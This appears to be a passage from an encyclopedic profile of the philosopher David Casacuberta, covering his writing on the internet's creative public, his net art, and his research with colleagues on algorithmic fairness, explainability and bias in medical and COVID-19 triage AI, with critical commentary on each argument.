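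Its subtitle states the thesis that on the internet the creator is the public. In print or broadcasting, a few people make a work and many receive it, but online the recipients can also add to it, alter it and pass it on. This fits the Gilmore effect rather well, since there the public copies what a censor wants to remove. But copying a document takes a few seconds and writing a good one may take months, so the thesis is more convincing about who can create than about who does. Whoever builds the site or software also decides a good deal about what the public can make with it.

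Casacuberta returned to the subject in "Cada hombre, un artista" ("Every man, an artist"), an essay in the collection *Creación e Inteligencia Colectiva* (Baigorri, Bravo et al., 2005). The title echoes a slogan of the German artist Joseph Beuys, who held that everyone has creative powers and can use them to shape society. The collection came out of zemos98, a festival of audiovisual culture in Seville, and its other essays dealt with remixing, participatory journalism and payment for creators. The organisers released the book under a licence that let anyone copy it for non-commercial purposes but not alter it.

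He made digital art as well as writing about it. With Marco Bellonzi he created *X-Reloaded*, a work of net art, which uses the internet as its medium. It won first prize in Ingenio 400, a competition that Spain's culture ministry helped to organise. Casacuberta also worked on *Autobahn*, a map of electronic music, and on *Hiperiment*, a hypertext installation for the 2004 edition of Kosmopolis, a literature festival in Barcelona. Hypertext suits the idea of a creative public because readers choose which links to follow, although they don't write the text themselves.

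If the public is the creator, people who can't get online or don't know how to use the tools are left out. Casacuberta dealt with this problem in his European projects at Trànsit Projectes. Interacció names two of them, *E-Learning for E-inclusion* and *Face Value*. According to CCCB, he was also a member of a Spanish think-tank, where he was especially interested in how citizens could take part in politics online.

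With Àngel Mestres he wrote an introduction to cultural networks in 2006 and, a year later, an essay called "Del casal al laboratorio" ("From the community centre to the laboratory"). At the 2010 conference on cultural policy in Barcelona, he presented guidelines for designing art projects that encourage people to take part. By then he evidently did not expect the internet to turn the public into creators by itself, and thought someone had to plan for it. He and Senges had also argued in 2008 that governments had to pay for public places where people without a connection could get online.

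## What does he argue about the ethics of artificial intelligence?

Casacuberta argues that an algorithm can be accurate and still treat people unjustly, and that more data won't always fix this. He developed the argument mainly with Ariel Guersenzvaig, first for decisions such as parole and credit, and then for medicine.

### Moral expertise

They began with Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who spent decades criticising artificial intelligence. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages by which people become expert at something like chess or driving:

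1. A novice follows the rules whatever the situation.
2. An advanced beginner starts to notice features of the situation that affect how the rules apply.
3. A competent performer has too many rules to follow, so she picks a goal and plans around what matters for it.
4. A proficient performer sees at once what matters, but still has to work out what to do.
5. An expert sees what to do and does it, and stops to analyse only when something is new or goes wrong.

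Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought people learn ethics as they learn chess, by following rules at first. A beginner obeys a maxim against lying, while an expert lies or tells the truth as the situation requires. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig (2019), in *Using Dreyfus' legacy to understand justice in algorithm-based processes*, accept most of this but think moral learning starts earlier. Chess players usually learn the rules first, but children meet liars and thieves in fairy tales and cartoons long before anyone teaches them a rule about lying. So some moral understanding is "pre-reflective", meaning people have it before they can put it into words.

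They argue that neither of the main ways of building AI captures this understanding. A program made of explicit rules stays at the novice's stage. A machine learning program, which finds patterns in past examples, can learn things that nobody has stated as a rule, but the examples may include past injustice. Their main case is COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants (45% against 24%).

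Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig attribute the racial bias in COMPAS to the large number of black people in American prisons, which they say led the program to use race as a shortcut. That isn't quite right, because COMPAS doesn't ask for a defendant's race, though it does ask about things like earlier arrests, which can stand in for race.

They think a fair machine would need moral concepts that it could cite to justify a decision, and pattern recognition that captured everyday moral judgements. It would also need to be able to look at a situation from several perspectives, and have enough autonomy to make sense of its surroundings, perhaps with the help of artificial emotions. They think researchers first suspected COMPAS because something about its decisions felt wrong, and that a machine would need something like that feeling. They didn't expect such a machine soon. Until then, they wanted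 committees to examine the code and training examples of any algorithm whose decisions have to be fair. The committees would include ordinary citizens as well as computer scientists and ethicists, because moral understanding isn't limited to specialists.

Relying on this feeling is a problem because people acquire it from the same society that produced the data. A child who learns about thieves from stories may also learn what a thief is supposed to look like. Dreyfus can't easily correct for this, because he checks an expert's reactions against other experts' reactions, and a whole profession can share a prejudice. ProPublica's journalists may well have started with a hunch, but they measured the bias by comparing scores with later arrests for thousands of people. This method is closer to the detached analysis that Dreyfus ranked below intuition. Mixed committees are a partial answer, since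 people from different backgrounds are less likely to have the same blind spots.

Feeling that something is unfair also doesn't determine which standard of fairness to use. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants, which also sounds fair. Researchers soon proved that when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards, so a committee would have to choose one and defend its choice.

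In an essay for CCCB Lab from about 2018, Casacuberta makes a more radical objection. He imagines a judge who finds a man guilty because of his first name, age, neighbourhood and school grades. He thinks this would be a scandal even if the method were right every time. To explain why, he uses the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's distinction between the causes of an action and the reasons for it. A neighbourhood may help to predict a crime, but it gives no reason to hold this man responsible. The 2019 paper includes a similar case from banking, in which American Express cut a customer's credit from $10,800 to $3,800 because other people who used the same shops had a poor record of repayment.

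His real example in the essay is HART, a program that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. His argument is convincing about verdicts, but the police used HART to help decide which suspects could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution, and a forecast is relevant to that decision. Forecasts are even more clearly relevant in medicine, so his later work on health needed a different argument.

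### Explaining what a system is for

Most research on explainability is technical, such as work to show which part of an image led a program to its answer. In *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022) propose something simpler, a short document in which developers explain how they understand the key concepts behind the system, how that understanding shaped the design, and why they think their choices were justified.

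Their example is a phone app that records snoring and warns of health risks. Its designers must have some idea of what health is, even if they never discuss it. They might agree with the American philosopher Christopher Boorse, who defines health as statistically normal biological functioning for a person's age and sex. The app would then track factors such as weight, age and pauses in breathing, and might treat more than five pauses an hour as a warning. Or they might follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists what people must be able to do to live with dignity. They might then decide that housing, diet and places to exercise matter more than snoring, and that the app is measuring the wrong thing.

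Boorse's definition needs less data, and less sensitive data, and tends to produce simpler and more accurate models. But someone has to choose the group that counts as normal. Casacuberta and colleagues ask why "young adults" should be a proper comparison group when "people with obesity" is not. The reason seems to be that we already think of obesity as something to avoid, so a definition that was supposed to be purely factual depends on a value judgment.

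Nussbaum's approach has the opposite problem. It accounts for the social causes of illness but requires information about people's feelings and life plans. Nobody knows how to turn "being able to play" into a number, so developers use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want to know. Several studies have used a patient's type of insurance as a proxy for socio-economic status. Others have used activity on social networks, which leaves out people who aren't online.

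The document would take little effort to write, and it could expose a bad premise early. For example, a team that wants cameras to predict criminal intentions from the way people walk would have to state what theory connects the two, and an outsider could reject the project based on that answer. Casacuberta and colleagues answer the objection that engineers have no training in philosophy by saying that they are only asking engineers to write down ideas that already guide their work. In *Justificatory explanations*, Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta (2023) recommended the method to public health experts, many of whom may find the technical research inaccessible.

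A weakness is that a team can write a respectable account afterwards that has little to do with why it made its choices. Casacuberta and colleagues admit this, but think that outsiders can still test whether made-up reasons are good ones. Such a test helps someone who wants to know if a design is defensible, but is less useful to an investigator trying to find out why a design went wrong. *Justifiability and AI* (2026), a critique of software that generates explanations after the fact, argues that an effective explanation should be able to give the reason that moved someone to act, as distinct from a reason that would justify the act.

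### Bias in the pandemic

Casacuberta worked with more concrete material in a COVID-19 project led by Àngel Puyol. He and nine colleagues wrote *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel et al., 2022), a review of existing research. They started with 1,054 articles and kept 20. Thirteen of these covered only contact-tracing apps, such as Singapore's TraceTogether, three covered only triage or predicting patients' risk, and four covered both. The findings on triage and risk prediction therefore come from seven articles, and the team did not test any of the programs directly.

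Differences in how countries collect medical records can introduce bias. One of the reviewed studies used an international dataset to sort COVID-19 patients into six groups. The two groups with mild disease came from China and the four with severe disease came from the Philippines, and the two countries had collected their records differently. A program trained on these data could treat a difference in record-keeping as a difference in illness. Delgado and colleagues also found that some models came from wealthy hospitals whose patients were unlike the general population, and that none of the 20 articles specifically addressed gender bias.

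In the follow-up article, *Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems* (2023), de Manuel, Delgado and colleagues concentrated on triage and risk prediction. They used a classification of bias by the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London. Bias can come from unrepresentative training data, from the choice of what information to use, or from the statistical method. It can also appear later, when a hospital uses a program in a setting it wasn't designed for or staff misread the result. De Manuel and colleagues were most concerned about social determinants of health, such as income, housing and education, which developers had not considered systematically.

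In an example with invented numbers, a hospital has ten ventilators and twenty patients, ten from district A and ten from district B, and nobody survives without a ventilator. In the old records, 80 of 100 ventilated patients from A survived, but only 60 of 100 from B. A program trained on those records therefore gives all ten ventilators to the patients from A.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why B did worse. If its patients used to go to an understaffed hospital that has since closed, everyone now has the same 80% chance, and the gap in the program's forecasts is false. But if more people in B have badly controlled diabetes, the gap may be real.

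| | All ten ventilators to A | Five to each district |
|---|---|---|
| False gap (everyone has an 80% chance) | 8 survive, all from A | 8 survive, 4 from A and 4 from B |
| Real gap (80% in A, 60% in B) | 8 survive, all from A | 7 survive, 4 from A and 3 from B |

If the gap is false, the program saves no extra lives, and everyone from B dies. If the hospital then adds these deaths to its records without noting who had a ventilator, B's recorded survival rate falls from 60% to about 55%, and the next version of the program will rank B even lower.

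If the gap is real, an even split saves one fewer life on average. Better data can't solve this, because the forecasts are already correct. De Manuel and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a program favours patients with a longer life expectancy and so systematically denies ventilators to disabled people. They call this immoral even though it achieves the public health aim, but they offer no rule for how many lives to give up for fairness. Someone who thinks triage should save as many lives as possible would disagree that the program is immoral.

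The diabetes example that de Manuel and colleagues give raises the same difficulty. Diabetes makes COVID-19 more dangerous, and controlling it well often requires insulin. But some patients in the United States and Singapore believe that insulin damages the organs, and some Muslims in Canada worry that it will interfere with fasting. A program that uses only biological data may give these patients a poor prognosis and a low priority. De Manuel and colleagues count this as bias, although they define algorithmic bias as systematic error and the prognosis may contain no error.

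De Manuel and colleagues take a more useful definition from the researcher Mirjam Pot and her colleagues, who call a bias bad if it increases unjust inequalities in health and good if it reduces them. On that view, a hospital might deliberately adjust a program in favour of groups that medicine has neglected. De Manuel and colleagues think this is somewhat controversial but worth exploring.

De Manuel and colleagues list checklists, technical standards, certificates, software toolkits and ethical guidelines as remedies for bias. One toolkit, Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, audits risk predictions for bias. They have doubts about checklists, because yes-or-no questions can make a hard decision look like paperwork. Audits can examine the code or the effects of its decisions, but they often come after the design is finished. De Manuel and colleagues want ethical assessment to begin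 at the design stage, with social scientists and ethicists involved, and an independent body to review the systems. The advice is sensible, but they don't test any of the tools on a real triage program, so it's hard to know how much bias the tools would remove.

### Public health and breast disease

Casacuberta is currently researching ways to detect and reduce bias in medical AI and to make machine learning explainable, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. He also studies how machine learning resembles and differs from the population statistics used in public health. Both make predictions about one person from facts about others. An epidemiologist might report the rate of a disease among smokers in their fifties, and anyone can ask whether that is the right group. A machine learning program may combine hundreds of features to estimate one smoker's risk, which makes it much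 harder to see whom she has been compared with, or whether the data included enough people like her. This is presumably why he studies bias and explainability together.

Casacuberta's chapter on algorithmic bias appeared in *Epistemología e innovación en medicina* (2021), which he edited with Anna Estany. If medicine is a design science, as the book's introduction argues, a diagnostic program must benefit patients as well as be accurate.

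He and Guersenzvaig returned to the concept of health in a 2024 chapter, "Intimidad e integridad en epidemiología" ("Intimacy and integrity in epidemiology"). They draw on the American philosopher Thomas Kasulis, who contrasts two cultural outlooks. In the "integrity" outlook, people are separate individuals and knowledge is something anyone can check. In the "intimacy" outlook, relationships are part of who people are, and some knowledge comes only from long familiarity, such as being able to tell an old friend's mood at a glance. Epidemiology usually counts separate individuals and measures their risk factors, so it mostly fits the integrity outlook. They were probably trying to include the intimacy outlook as well.

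In 2022 Casacuberta and colleagues argued that a human should make the diagnosis with a machine's help, and that a little less accuracy is welcome if it brings more equity. In April 2025 he published a four-page article on the ethics and philosophy of AI in breast disease in the Spanish journal *Revista de Senología y Patología Mamaria*. The journal's readers are specialists who increasingly have to decide how far to trust a program's diagnosis.

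Recent results suggest that this position could sacrifice more than a little accuracy. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. If results like these hold in clinics, a doctor who overrules the system will often make the diagnosis worse.

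So the case for keeping a human in charge has to rest on other grounds, such as a patient's claim to reasons she can understand and the need for a person who answers for mistakes. Bias also remains a concern, because a high average can hide poor results for one group. Casacuberta and colleagues cite a study in which programs that read chest X-rays did worst for female patients, even though the datasets had only slightly fewer women than men.

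### Prediction, superintelligence and regulation

Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta (2023), in *Presentación de la sección sobre Inteligencia artificial, datos y objetividad*, criticise "dataism", the belief that algorithms with enough data can produce objective knowledge without hypotheses or theories. Their main target is a 2008 essay in which the technology journalist Chris Anderson announced the end of theory. They think the numbers seem neutral but hide earlier choices and values. This is a fair criticism of Anderson, but a program can still make useful predictions without a theory. They mention programs that learn to detect melanomas from photographs with no prior model of what a melanoma is.

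The subtitle of Casacuberta's earlier book, *La era de Casandra* ("The age of Cassandra", 2021), describes it as *una apología del no saber*, a defence of not knowing. In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold the future correctly but nobody believed her. The title and subtitle suggest that the book, like the later criticism of dataism, disputes the claim that we can predict everything, though they only outline its thesis.

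His views on very powerful AI have varied. In the essay for CCCB Lab he called himself "agnostic" about whether machines could ever rival human abilities. He saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, but suspected they wouldn't for a long time. In 2019 Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig treated superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a possible project that would require ethical evaluation.

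By 2023, Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta were much more dismissive of talk of existential risk from AI. They called it apocalyptic and counted it among the "pseudoproblems" that have no impact today and distract philosophers from real ones. They made the same complaint about asking whether a driverless car should hit a baby or a homeless person, and thought it more useful to ask what kind of transport a city needs.

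They are right that philosophers have limited time, and that biased programs were already harming people. But a danger can be real before it has any effect, and people who prepare for pandemics or earthquakes aren't working on pseudoproblems. The claim is also harder to defend now that companies let AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision. This is Casacuberta's clearest known statement on catastrophic risk, although he may have said more since in Spanish or Catalan interviews. The Lifeboat Foundation lists him as an adviser, but its entry on him covers his work on media and emotion and doesn't mention his views on such risks.

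He is much more definite about regulation. De Manuel and colleagues noted that more than 75 organisations had issued guidelines on AI ethics, and warned that without enforcement the guidelines could become a whitewash, or an excuse for large companies to avoid the law. They welcomed Spain's plan for a public agency, AESIA, to audit algorithms, but wondered whether it could resist market pressure.

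The 2019 demand for open code and training data would be harder to meet in a hospital, where the training data are patients' records. An agency with confidential access could check the records without publishing them, which is probably better for medicine than full openness.
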